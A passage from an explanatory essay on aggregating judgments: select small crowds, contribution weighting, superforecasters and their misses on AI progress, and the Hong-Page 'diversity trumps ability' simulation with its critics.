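Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that this crowd still did better than its individual members. The two findings are compatible because Simmons and colleagues asked whether the crowd made good predictions, while the re-analysis compared the crowd with its own members. Even a badly biased crowd can do better than its members. The bettors resemble the people judging the unfamiliar breed, whose mean estimate was far more accurate than a typical member's but far less accurate than that of someone who knew about the problem.

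Under majority voting, the same bias could have made the crowd slightly worse than its members. Suppose favourites beat the altered spread 45 per cent of the time, and each bettor picks the favourite in 89 per cent of games, regardless of the result. The majority picks the favourite nearly every time, so it is right 45 per cent of the time. A typical bettor, who sometimes picks the underdog by chance, is right 46 per cent of the time. Someone who always picked the underdog would be right 55 per cent of the time.

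### Small crowds of good judges

We can also rank people by past accuracy and average the estimates of the best few. This drops the weakest judges and keeps most of the benefit of averaging, which comes from the first few people. Identifying some of the better judges is also easier than finding the single best one.

Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table shows each strategy's error, with the average member's error set to 1. The small crowds had two to ten members, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

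| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most accurate person on the last question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the most accurate person on all past questions | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average a small crowd chosen on the last question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average a small crowd chosen on all past questions | 0.58 | 0.76 |

In both sets of data, following the person with the best record was worse than averaging everyone. Small crowds were about as accurate as the full average, and sometimes more so. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, the version of the paper published in 2014, covers 90 sets of data and recommends averaging the top five.

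Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied a much larger crowd of 61,635 managers in an online fantasy football game. Managers pick teams of real footballers from the English Premier League and score points when those players do well. Each week they name a captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked the managers by their experience and results in earlier seasons, then compared ways of choosing a captain throughout the 2012–13 season.

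| Way of choosing a captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| Copy a manager chosen at random | 212 |
| Copy a random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| Copy a random manager from the top 10 | 302 |
| Take the most popular captain among all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Take the most popular captain among the top 10,000, or any smaller top group | over 300 |

The vote of the top 10,000 managers beat 93 per cent of the people who cast it, and beat the vote of the whole crowd by more than 20 points. The evidence for the second result is weaker than it might seem from the number of managers, because the season had only 38 weeks and groups of different sizes must often have chosen the same captain. A few good matches could therefore account for much of the difference.

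Goldstein and colleagues explain how extra voters can do harm even when all of them know something. In their model, managers choose independently between two players, and the manager ranked m is right with probability

1/2 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1).

The best manager is right 80 per cent of the time, the 60th 59 per cent and the 100th 54 per cent. Every manager is better than a coin toss, but a majority vote is most accurate with 61 voters. Using the formula, a majority of 61 voters is estimated to be right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for 1,000 voters and 62 per cent for 10,000. The lower-ranked managers are so close to guessing that they add almost nothing but noise, and with enough of them, their random votes outweigh those of the managers who know more. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover voters of such unequal competence.

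An organiser who averages or counts votes with equal weights therefore shouldn't assume that more people are always better. But the model assumes we know the correct ranking of the managers. If the ranking were random, a larger group would usually be safer.

### How long a record is needed

A short record is weak evidence of who is better. Suppose two unbiased judges have independent errors, with standard deviations of 50 and 60 lb, and we choose the one with the lower average squared error on past questions.

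| Past answers from each judge | Chance of choosing the better judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 100 | 97% |

A hundred past answers would almost always let us identify the better judge, whose typical error is 50 lb, but averaging the two judges gives a typical error of 39 lb without any record. Davis-Stober and colleagues similarly conclude that, for biased crowds, a weighted average is nearly always better than picking the best member, unless we can identify that person with certainty.

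Choosing a small group takes less evidence than choosing one person, but how much less depends on the task. In Mannes and colleagues' laboratory data, no small group chosen on a single past answer beat the average of everyone, and it took a group of five to match it. When groups were chosen on the full record, two people were enough to match the average, and seven beat it. Among the economists, a group of three chosen on one past forecast beat the average.

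Longer records help if people's relative skill is stable. In *Consensus*, a university lecture on the 2014 paper, Tisdall (2026) points out that small crowds in the paper's simulations improved with longer records, but by less and less. Old results may mislead when conditions change. In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) used records of different lengths to choose small groups of American and European economists. They ran 30 comparisons, covering growth, inflation and unemployment.

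| Record used to choose the group | Group's squared error, as a share of the whole crowd's | Comparisons in which the group beat the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | 0.84 | 83% |
| Previous four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Previous eight quarters | 0.91 | 77% |
| All past quarters | 1.01 | 73% |

Recent results seem to have been more useful than old ones, but a real user might not have been able to achieve these gains. If economists forecast the whole year's growth in April and again in July, nobody can score the April forecasts by July because the year isn't over. Olsson and Loveday describe choosing people on the previous quarter's accuracy but don't mention waiting for the results. If they didn't wait, they used information that a real user wouldn't have had yet. The same doubt applies to the study by Mannes and colleagues, in which economists made six-month forecasts every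 three months.

Another of Mannes and colleagues' tests avoids this problem, because the *Wall Street Journal* collected six-month forecasts only every six months. The test used 11 economists' forecasts of an American interest rate from 24 successive surveys. The average of all 11 was typically off by 0.48 percentage points. The average of the best two from the previous survey was off by 0.51, the best three by 0.47 and the best six by 0.46. Choosing the best three or six therefore helped a little, but with so few surveys the difference could be due to chance.

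In the same study, 80 students chose whose forecast to use in each survey and earned more for accuracy. Those who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked one economist 80 per cent of the time. Those who could also select a subset usually did so, but most often chose only two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by choosing the full average every time.

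### Weighting people by what they contribute

If we rank people by accuracy, we overlook the value of a judge whose errors differ from everyone else's. The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen therefore proposed measuring each member's contribution, which is how much worse the crowd would have done without that person. We can calculate this for the five people who guessed the weight of the 600-kilogram bullock. The squared error of their mean guess was 900.

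| Member | Own error (kg) | Crowd's squared error without this member | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −15 | 1,702 | +802 |
| Ben | +5 | 1,314 | +414 |
| Carla | +10 | 1,225 | +325 |
| Dev | +20 | 1,056 | +156 |
| Eva | +130 | 25 | −875 |

Ben was the most accurate, but Ana contributed the most because only she guessed too low. Budescu and Chen average each person's contribution over many past questions, drop everyone whose average is negative, and weight the others by their averages. They tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast nearly 200 current events. It was more accurate than both an unweighted average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy. Olsson and Loveday report that, when applied to European economists, the method improved forecasts of inflation but not of growth.

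Each person's contribution depends on who else is in the crowd. Once Eva leaves, the mean of the other four is 605, and removing Dev as well would make it exactly 600, so Dev's contribution changes from +156 to −25. Olsson and Loveday therefore remove one person at a time and recalculate everyone's contribution after each step. In their 30 comparisons, this method had the lowest average error, 26 per cent below the whole crowd's, with groups of about ten people. When the record covered only one quarter, the exact weights that Budescu and Chen recommend reduced the error by only 4 per cent on average. It was safer to use the contributions to choose the members and then weight them equally.

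Olsson and Loveday compared ten methods on the same economists, so the best method's advantage is probably partly due to luck. The advantage would also be smaller in real use if they chose members using results that nobody had at the time.

### Superforecasters

The best-known selected crowd comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. In 2011 it entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with 100 to 150 questions a year on world events. The project recruited several thousand volunteers, most of them not specialists, and beat the other research teams. After each year it selected roughly the top 2 per cent as "superforecasters" and put them together in teams.

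Superforecasters are experts chosen for their past accuracy, and their skill lasted. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent of them kept that status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, almost none would have. Each was selected on a record that often covered dozens of questions, and the next year's questions were similar.

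The columnist David Ignatius reported in 2013 that the project's best forecasters were about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information, but the data behind that comparison are not public. Selection alone also doesn't explain the superforecasters' advantage, since the project trained its forecasters and let them work in teams. Superforecasters shared information with other very good forecasters, which ordinary volunteers could not do.

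*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that elite forecasters had an advantage whether they traded in a prediction market or stated probabilities in a poll. The two systems were equally good at identifying these forecasters. The paper advises managers to find and use small, select crowds.

AI systems have recently caught up with these forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its standard test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) had reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so for many such questions an AI system is now the practical alternative to a crowd.

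### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters did much worse at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low.

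| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of each group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
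| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

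Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much. Company leaders erred in the other direction, so including their forecasts would have moved the average closer to the truth. Many people had discounted those forecasts because company leaders have an obvious financial interest in optimism.

It is less clear that the superforecasters have a lasting bias about AI. The questions in the table are closely related, because faster progress in AI raises the answers to all of them. The formula for the effective number of judges applies to questions too. If errors on five questions have a correlation of 0.8, the five are worth only about 1.2 independent questions. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would continue, and he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower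 trends. The faster trend continued, so all such forecasts were too low. If it had stopped, the company leaders might have been furthest from the truth and the superforecasters closest. The ranking of the groups is therefore based on something close to a single result.

A forecaster's range can also be sound when the central figure is wrong. The outcome fell within Todd's range in three of his five formal forecasts. When questions are this closely related, even a forecaster with well-judged ranges will occasionally miss nearly all of them at once.

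Most of the forecasters expected AI to have had no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. They shared an error about how fast the technology would improve and how quickly people would pay for it.

Still, the case suggests that a good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their status mainly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that things will stay roughly the same is often a good start. That assumption would lead to bad forecasts in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The AI experts did better here, but they made the same mistake despite their credentials. Anyone who now chooses company leaders as the best guides to the next 18 months is relying on one result, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s readers would have done with Sohn.

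### Conditions that favour the crowd

- **The members share little bias.** A bias of 40 lb was enough to make 100 cattle judges lose to an expert they would otherwise have beaten, and the football bettors lost to a simple rule of backing underdogs.
- **Nobody is consistently much better than the rest.** The crowd beat nearly everyone over 20 questions about shop prices, but not over 20 questions about populations.
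- **The expert has only credentials.** Five undergraduates together predicted experimental results better than one professor.
- **Records are short, or come from a different kind of question.** The best economist of 2005 fell to the middle of the panel or below within six months, and good records in geopolitics did not carry over to AI.
- **The weaker members still know something useful.** In Goldstein and colleagues' model, adding thousands of voters who were nearly guessing made the majority less accurate than its best member.

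## The Hong-Page result: can random teams beat teams of the best?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong of Loyola University Chicago and Scott Page asked who should be on a team searching for a better solution to a problem. They found that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. They summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

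The diversity in Hong and Page's result is cognitive. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that they divide it into perspectives (ways of representing the possible solutions) and heuristics (ways of searching through them). In *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, DeGroat reports Page's example of the founders of Ben & Jerry's developing a new ice-cream flavour. They arranged pints on a table by the number and size of the chunks, then moved from pint to neighbouring pint until no neighbour tasted better. A consultant who arranged the same pints by calories would have tasted different neighbours and might have found a better pint, even though the founders knew more about ice cream.

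### The simulation

Hong and Page represented a problem as a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value of up to 100. Each point stands for a possible solution, and its value is how good that solution is. Point 1 follows point 2,000, so point 5 is ten steps after point 1,995.

A searcher is an ordered list of three different step lengths. If these can be anything from 1 to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. A searcher tries its step lengths in order, over and over, and moves only when the new point has a higher value. It stops when none of the three leads anywhere higher. The searcher (3, 7, 12) might proceed like this from point 112, if that point is worth 80:

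| Step length | New point | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115 | 62 | stays at 112 |
| 7 | 119 | 91 | moves to 119 |
| 12 | 131 | 40 | stays at 119 |
| 3 | 122 | 95 | moves to 122 |
| 7 | 129 | 33 | stays at 122 |
| 12 | 134 | 71 | stays at 122 |
| 3 | 125 | 58 | stops at 122 |

A searcher's ability is its average final value over all 2,000 starting points.

The members of a group take turns, each searching from where the previous one got stuck. After the last member's turn the first tries again, and the group stops when no member can find a better point. If the searcher in the table had a teammate with a step length of 5, the teammate would try point 127, and the group would move there if that point was worth more than 95.

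Hong and Page compared a group of the highest scorers with a group picked at random. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The nine best searchers averaged 92.53, and nine picked at random averaged 94.82. The random group's advantage was only about two points in a hundred, but it was very reliable, with the random group winning on 97.6 per cent of the rings.

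All the searchers see the same ring, so they differ only in their heuristics. The simulation contains nothing like the consultant's rearranged pints.

### Why the random groups won

Searchers that do well on the same ring tend to resemble each other. On one ring that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine of the best searchers used the step lengths 4 and 12, and between them they used only five different step lengths (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12). The researchers list the best nine for ten rings, and the number of different step lengths in each group ranges from four to seven. Nine random searchers have, on average, about 11 of the 12 possible step lengths between them.

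This matters because a group stops only when all its step lengths fail. A group with five step lengths is stuck once it has checked five other points and found none higher, whereas a group with 11 can still try six more. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that nearly half of random groups of ten have all 12 step lengths, so they can try every move the model allows.

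A single searcher with all 12 step lengths would get stuck just as rarely. The random group's advantage therefore depends on the rule that limits each individual to three. It also depends on a score that counts only the final value and ignores the number of attempts. In a real team, extra attempts take work, because someone has to explain and test each new idea.

### The theorem

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. With a correction that came later, it assumes that:

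- all searchers agree on the value of every solution, one solution is the best, and no two have the same value
- a searcher never moves to a worse solution, and gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped
- no searcher finds the best solution from every starting point
- from every solution except the best, at least one searcher in the pool can find an improvement
- one searcher has a higher average score than any other
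- members of a group take turns until nobody can improve
- the pool contains unlimited copies of every searcher.

Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean that someone can always find an improvement. The theorem is that, given all these assumptions, with probability one there is a team size N₁ and a larger number N such that a team of N₁ random searchers does better than the N₁ best of N randomly drawn searchers.

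For example, suppose there are four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Searcher 1 goes from A to C and from B to D. Searcher 2 goes from A to B and from C to D. Searcher 3 goes only from B to C. Each searcher stays put at every other solution.

| Team | Starting from A | From B | From C | Average value, including a start at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1, alone or with copies of itself | C | D | C | 3.5 |
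| Searcher 2 alone | B | B | D | 3 |
| Searcher 3 alone | A | C | C | 2.75 |
| Searchers 1 and 2 | D | D | D | 4 |
| Searchers 2 and 3 | D | D | D | 4 |
| Searchers 1 and 3, with 1 going first | C | D | C | 3.5 |
| Searchers 1 and 3, with 3 going first | C | C | C | 3.25 |

Searcher 1 is the best individual, but it gets stuck at C, and so would any number of copies of it. Searcher 2 can move from C to D, so the two together always find the best solution. Even the two weakest searchers, 2 and 3, always reach D together. Hong and Page's main insight is that a team's performance depends on whether its members can make progress from the points where others get stuck.

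Differing from the best searcher is not enough, however. Searcher 3 differs from searcher 1 but also gets stuck at C. If searcher 3 goes first from B, it even does harm by moving the team to C, whereas searcher 1 would have gone straight to D. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having a searcher that is more able where the others fail.

Suppose we pick ten searchers at random, with copies allowed. About 98 per cent of the time, the team will include searcher 2 and at least one of the others, and it will then always reach D. If we instead make a very large number of draws and keep the ten best, we get ten copies of searcher 1, which average 3.5, so the random team does better, as in the theorem.

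The result changes if there is only one of each searcher. The best pair is then 1 and 2, which always reaches D. A random pair can do no better, and one time in three it will be 1 and 3, which does worse.

### Thompson's objections

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in her 2014 article *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She called the theorem little more than a restatement of its assumptions. Those assumptions imply that the whole pool working together always finds the best solution and that copies of the best searcher sometimes don't, so the whole pool beats the copies.

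She illustrates the role of the copies with six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce about 1,700 copies of the best searcher, so the fifty best are all copies of that one. The random team wins because it contains the best searcher and the other five. But an employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and the theorem doesn't cover teams that contain only part of the pool.

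Thompson also found a gap in the original statement. Hong and Page had required only that, for each solution except the best, at least one searcher could move away from it. If two solutions have the same value, searchers might swap one for the other without improving anything, and the theorem can fail. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. Grim and colleagues regard this as a minor correction and point out that Page had already added an assumption that closes the gap in his 2007 book *The Difference*.

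A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't cover the simulation, so it can't support the simulation's result. Thompson used Hong and Page's original step lengths, which ran from 1 to 20. From the second-highest point on the ring, the only improvement is the highest point, and a searcher can reach it only if it lies within the next 20 points. On a random ring this happens about one time in a hundred. Otherwise, every searcher in the pool gets stuck at the second-highest point, which breaks the theorem's assumption that someone can always find an improvement.

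Thompson reproduced that result but doubted that diversity caused it. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two searchers by comparing their lists position by position. The lists (1, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 5) differ in one place, while (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in all three. When Thompson built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness itself, which often improves computer algorithms. She added that the measure could just as well be called hostility, in which case we would have to conclude that hostility trumps ability.

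### Diversity or randomness?

The philosopher Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied that Hong and Page had the right explanation but the wrong measure. His alternative is coverage, the share of available step lengths that appear anywhere in the group (summarised in Landemore and Sakai, 2024, *Revisiting Plato’s Cave*). The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position, but a group gains no new step lengths by having both.

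A group can therefore have maximum diversity on Hong and Page's measure but poor coverage. The ten searchers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on, wrapping around to (10, 1, 2), differ from each other in every position but use only ten of the 20 step lengths.

The two groups that Thompson prints as examples support Singer.

| | Ten best searchers | Ten random searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity by position (maximum 135) | 120 | 131 |
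| Different step lengths (maximum 20) | 10 | 19 |

By position the groups look almost equally diverse, but the random group has nearly twice as many step lengths to try.

The decisive test is whether groups built for high coverage do better than random ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues built such groups in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, by avoiding repeated step lengths wherever possible, and these groups clearly beat random groups at every setting tested. Singer is right on this point, and Thompson's experiment shows only that Hong and Page had chosen a poor measure of diversity.

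In his 2015 reply to Thompson, which Landemore and Sakai quote, Page agreed that nobody could prove that diverse groups always beat groups of the best, and said that he and Hong had only identified sufficient conditions. That describes the theorem fairly, but in *The Difference* he had written that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". He had also advised an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants to keep the theorem in mind and look for difference. Thompson's objection about copies applies directly to that advice.

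Landemore and Sakai answer the charge of triviality by saying that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that the result can still surprise people who trust experts. That is true, but Condorcet's theorem lets us calculate how accurate a group of a given size will be, whereas Hong and Page's guarantees only that some sufficiently large team exists. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but conclude that no one can responsibly use it to choose a real team of limited size.

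### When skill carries over to the next problem

Grim and colleagues also object that a searcher that does well on one random ring has simply been lucky, because neighbouring points on the ring are unrelated. The step lengths 4 and 12 dominated on one of their rings, but neither appeared among the best nine on the next two. Grim and colleagues reserve the word "expert" for searchers whose success carries over to similar problems.

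They made the rings smoother to create problems on which this could happen. For a smoothing factor of 5, they assigned random values to points about five apart and joined them with straight lines, so the ring had slopes to climb. They then compared groups of nine, still with step lengths from 1 to 12.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between searchers' scores on two such rings | Which group does better |
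|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | Random |
| 3 | 0.98 | Random |
| 4 | 0.98 | About equal |
| 6 | 0.98 | Best (76.0 against 75.6) |

On the smoother rings, the best searchers nearly always had the step lengths 1 and 12. With a step of 1, a searcher can follow any slope to its top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of jumping across a valley to a higher slope. These searchers would do well on other rings of the same kind.

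Grim and colleagues suggest that random groups do better only where it is doubtful that the best performers are experts. Their figures do not quite support this. With a smoothing factor of 2, a searcher's score on one ring already predicts its score on another very well, yet the random groups still win. The correlation covers all 1,320 searchers, so it may partly reflect searchers that do badly on every ring. But there does seem to be a narrow range of problems in which skill is real and a random group still beats a group of the most skilled.

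The best groups' advantage on smoother rings is also small, less than half a point in the example, so the change of winner is not a big reversal. In both cases, the model mainly shows which group wins and why. It is a poor guide to how much a real organisation would gain or lose.

Several other changes affect the outcome.

| Change | Who benefits | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| More step lengths to choose from | Random groups | Nine random searchers have about 17 different step lengths if there are 24 to choose from, compared with 11 out of 12. |
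| Larger groups | Random groups | Extra random members add more new step lengths than extra top performers do. |
| Everyone searches from the same point, and the group adopts the best result | Random groups | One member can no longer lead the rest to a poor place to continue from. |
| Smoother rings | Best performers | A few step lengths work well on every ring, and the best searchers have them. |

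With a smoothing factor of 8, for example, the best performers win when there are 12 step lengths to choose from, but the random groups win again when there are 24. Grim and colleagues' rough rule is that random groups do better when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.

Letting everyone search at once (a "tournament") makes a large difference on smoother rings. Hong and Page reported that their findings did not seem to depend on whether members searched in turn or together, which is true for the random rings they studied but not in general.

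### Mixed groups

An organisation can also mix top performers with random people instead of picking nine of one kind. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim and colleagues tested such mixed groups, again with 12 step lengths.

When members took turns on smoother rings, groups of nine improved as top performers replaced random members, until only one or two random members were left. Replacing those as well made the groups worse. When everyone searched at once, groups with three or four top performers did best, and every mixed group beat both the group of only top performers and the group of only random members.

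The reason is again coverage. The top performers supply the step lengths that usually work, but the second and third add little to the first. A few random members supply others to try when those fail. A top performer working alone did far worse than any of the groups.

These results suggest that diversity and ability shouldn't be treated as alternatives. A new member's value to a team depends on who is already in it, as Ana's contribution to the five cattle judges did. The best ninth member may be someone who can make progress where the other eight are stuck, rather than the strongest remaining candidate or a random one. In practice, that person is hard to identify.

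### Can the model represent ability at all?

Reijula and Kuorikoski think that Hong and Page's simulation can't test a trade-off between diversity and ability, because a random ring has no pattern that a more able agent could exploit. A method is useful only if the problem has such a pattern.

They therefore added a pattern called a "stairway", a sequence of rising values laid over a random ring. A group can climb it only with the right step lengths, so a stairway that needs steps of 5 and 12 is useless to a group that lacks either. The problem is more complex when the stairway requires a greater number of different step lengths.

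Groups of top performers clearly beat random groups when the groups were small and the stairway needed few step lengths. Random groups had a slight advantage when the groups were larger and the stairway needed more step lengths. With a stairway that needed three step lengths, the top performers did better in small groups, but the difference disappeared once groups had more than ten members, because the random groups then had nearly all the step lengths to try.

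Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested a model from a 2001 paper by Hong and Page that looks more like a real problem. A solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a design should include each of 20 features. A searcher's method is to reverse a particular set of these decisions and keep the change if the result is better. When the solutions had random values, the top performers beat the random group if the group started from the same place and used its methods in the same order as in the individual tests. Otherwise, neither group did systematically better.

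This is partly because reversing the same decisions twice restores the original solution, so combining methods can't take a searcher far from its starting point. With 20 decisions there are more than a million possible solutions, but a searcher with four methods can reach at most 2⁴ = 16 of them. An extra method adds new options but doesn't let the searcher reach distant parts of the problem the way it does on the ring. Reijula and Kuorikoski think cognitive diversity probably helps real groups, but they argue that neither model provides reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

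Romaniega also offers a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". It keeps the general form of Hong and Page's theorem but changes the assumptions, for example by removing the copies. With these changes, the more able group wins. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises. As the case with four solutions shows, banning copies can be enough to make the best team win where it would otherwise lose. Romaniega considers the new premises more realistic, and on copies this is plainly right. But we can't learn from either theorem how often real experts get stuck in the same place.

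*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) reports similar results in a model where groups vote instead of searching. Simulated agents judge which of two options is better, such as which of two patches holds more food. They check clues one at a time and choose based on the first that distinguishes the options. Skilled agents check the most reliable clues first, while unskilled ones check them in random order. Each group then takes a majority vote.

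When some clues were much more reliable than others, even 100 unskilled agents voting together did worse than one skilled agent. When the clues were about equally reliable, five or more unskilled agents could beat a skilled group. But the skilled agents there all checked the clues in exactly the same order, so voting together made them no better than one of them alone. When the skilled agents instead learnt the order from small separate samples, their orders differed a little, and their group beat the unskilled group even when the clues were about equally reliable.

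This suggests that duplication within a group matters well beyond Hong and Page's theorem. A group of the best does badly when its members are nearly identical, and in the models they are, either by definition or because they were all selected for their performance on one problem. Real experts may also think alike because they share textbooks and training, but we have to measure how alike they are.

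### From the ring to democracy

The result has been most influential in political philosophy. Grim and colleagues quote Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote in 2006 that Hong and Page had shown that diverse groups of non-experts do better than experts at solving many problems. She took this as support for democracy over rule by experts.

Landemore has built the fullest argument on it. Landemore (2013) claims that, other things being equal, "more is smarter". The argument has three steps:

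1. When groups solve problems, cognitive diversity is often more important than individual competence.
2. Including more people usually brings in more cognitive diversity.
3. An inclusive deliberation should therefore produce better results than one restricted to the supposedly cleverest people.

Landemore calls this "numbers trump ability". It is an argument about discussion, not about elections.

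The simulation gives only limited support to the first step. It compares nine top performers with nine random searchers, and the random group wins mainly on problems where success doesn't carry over to other problems. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues therefore object to treating the "best-performing agents" as political experts. The random group doesn't represent an uninformed public either, since its members never accept a worse solution.

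The second step holds in the model up to a point. Larger random groups have more step lengths, but only 12 are available and nine members already have about 11, so a thousand more people could add at most one. More people will keep helping only if they keep bringing methods the group lacks. That may be true of a country, where people know about different jobs and places, but the simulation assumes this without testing it.

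Landemore and Sakai accept that one model is not enough and that nobody had formally tested the claim about numbers. They searched 2,662 publications that cited Hong and Page's work and found ten that repeated the simulation or analysed the mathematics. All the studies that simulated random rings found that random groups did better than groups of the best performers. As problems became more predictable, the best performers improved relative to random groups. Landemore and Sakai conclude that ordinary citizens should decide by default when an issue is highly uncertain, and that experts should have a larger role as it becomes more predictable.

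This position is more careful than "more is smarter", and it fits the simulations well. But the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the ten studies, seven repeated the simulation. Five of these used or adapted Singer's program and the other two came from Reijula and Kuorikoski, so they share assumptions and could share errors. Testing many versions of the ring can show that the result doesn't depend on the details of the program, but not that politics resembles a ring.

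There are good reasons to doubt that the Hong-Page result applies to political decisions. In the model, all the searchers agree about which solution is better and can see it immediately. Citizens who disagree about how to spend a health budget may want different things, and even those with the same aims may not know for years whether a policy has worked. A group gains much less from having more good proposals if it can't recognise them. Experts might also be useful for judging proposals, but the model leaves this out because every searcher judges perfectly.

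Applying the advice also requires a way to tell how predictable an issue is. Landemore and Sakai tentatively use an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty together with each area of policy. Health care has one of the highest scores and monetary policy one of the lowest, so they suggest leaving health care to citizens and monetary policy to experts. But newspapers can link an issue with uncertainty even when specialists understand it well, and national security, which also scores low, can still bring surprises. The results of the simulations depend on whether success on one problem carries over to the next, which the index doesn't measure.

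The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson says, more modestly, that Hong and Page's work shows it isn't a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best group. The result can support this claim. Picking the fastest runners is the natural way to choose a relay team, but the same rule needn't hold for every team. This removes one argument for rule by experts, though it doesn't show that an inclusive assembly would usually do better.

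### Other uses of the result

Grim and colleagues list many other applications. A brief to the United States Supreme Court cited the work in support of diversity in the armed forces, and the University of California, Los Angeles, cited it when proposing a diversity requirement. Researchers in several sciences have used it to argue that recruiting more people from underrepresented groups will lead to more discoveries.

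These arguments need an extra step, from cognitive diversity to identity diversity. Page told DeGroat that differences in perspectives and heuristics could result from a person's race, gender, culture, education or experience. That may be so, but the searchers on the ring have none of these attributes, so the simulation can't show how strong the connection is. Grim and colleagues say that Hong and Page's result doesn't show that greater gender diversity would lead to more discoveries, just as their own results on smoother rings don't show that it would lead to fewer. They call for experiments and data on the specific kind of team in question. Page's later case for diverse workplaces needs the same evidence.

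## Page's diversity bonus, and what studies of real teams find

In *The Diversity Bonus* (2017), Scott Page applies the reasoning behind the Hong-Page simulation to workplaces. He uses "diversity bonus" to mean the gain in a team's performance that comes from its members' different cognitive tools. His main claim is therefore about cognitive diversity, with identity diversity as one possible source of it.

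Page uses the word "bonus" for two different gains. He told the political scientist Henry Farrell in an interview that when someone averages several people's predictions, the bonus is how much better the group does than its average member. The diversity prediction theorem guarantees this gain, which equals the spread of the estimates. When people design an aircraft together, the bonus comes from ideas that none of them would have had alone. Most employers care about this second kind of gain, which is not guaranteed.

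### The argument

Page calls a person's collection of tools a cognitive repertoire and divides it into five categories. The table shows which tasks each category helps with, as described in Page's *Beyond workplace Integration*, an extract from the book. The last three examples come from his 2007 article.

| Category | How two people might differ | Task it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Only one has seen last month's sales figures | Checking whether a claim is true |
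| Knowledge | One trained as a chemist, the other as a physicist | Checking whether a claim is true |
| Representations | One keeps the curry powder next to the cumin, the other arranges spices by colour | Solving problems |
| Heuristics | One speeds up an assembly line by splitting tasks, the other by reordering them | Solving problems |
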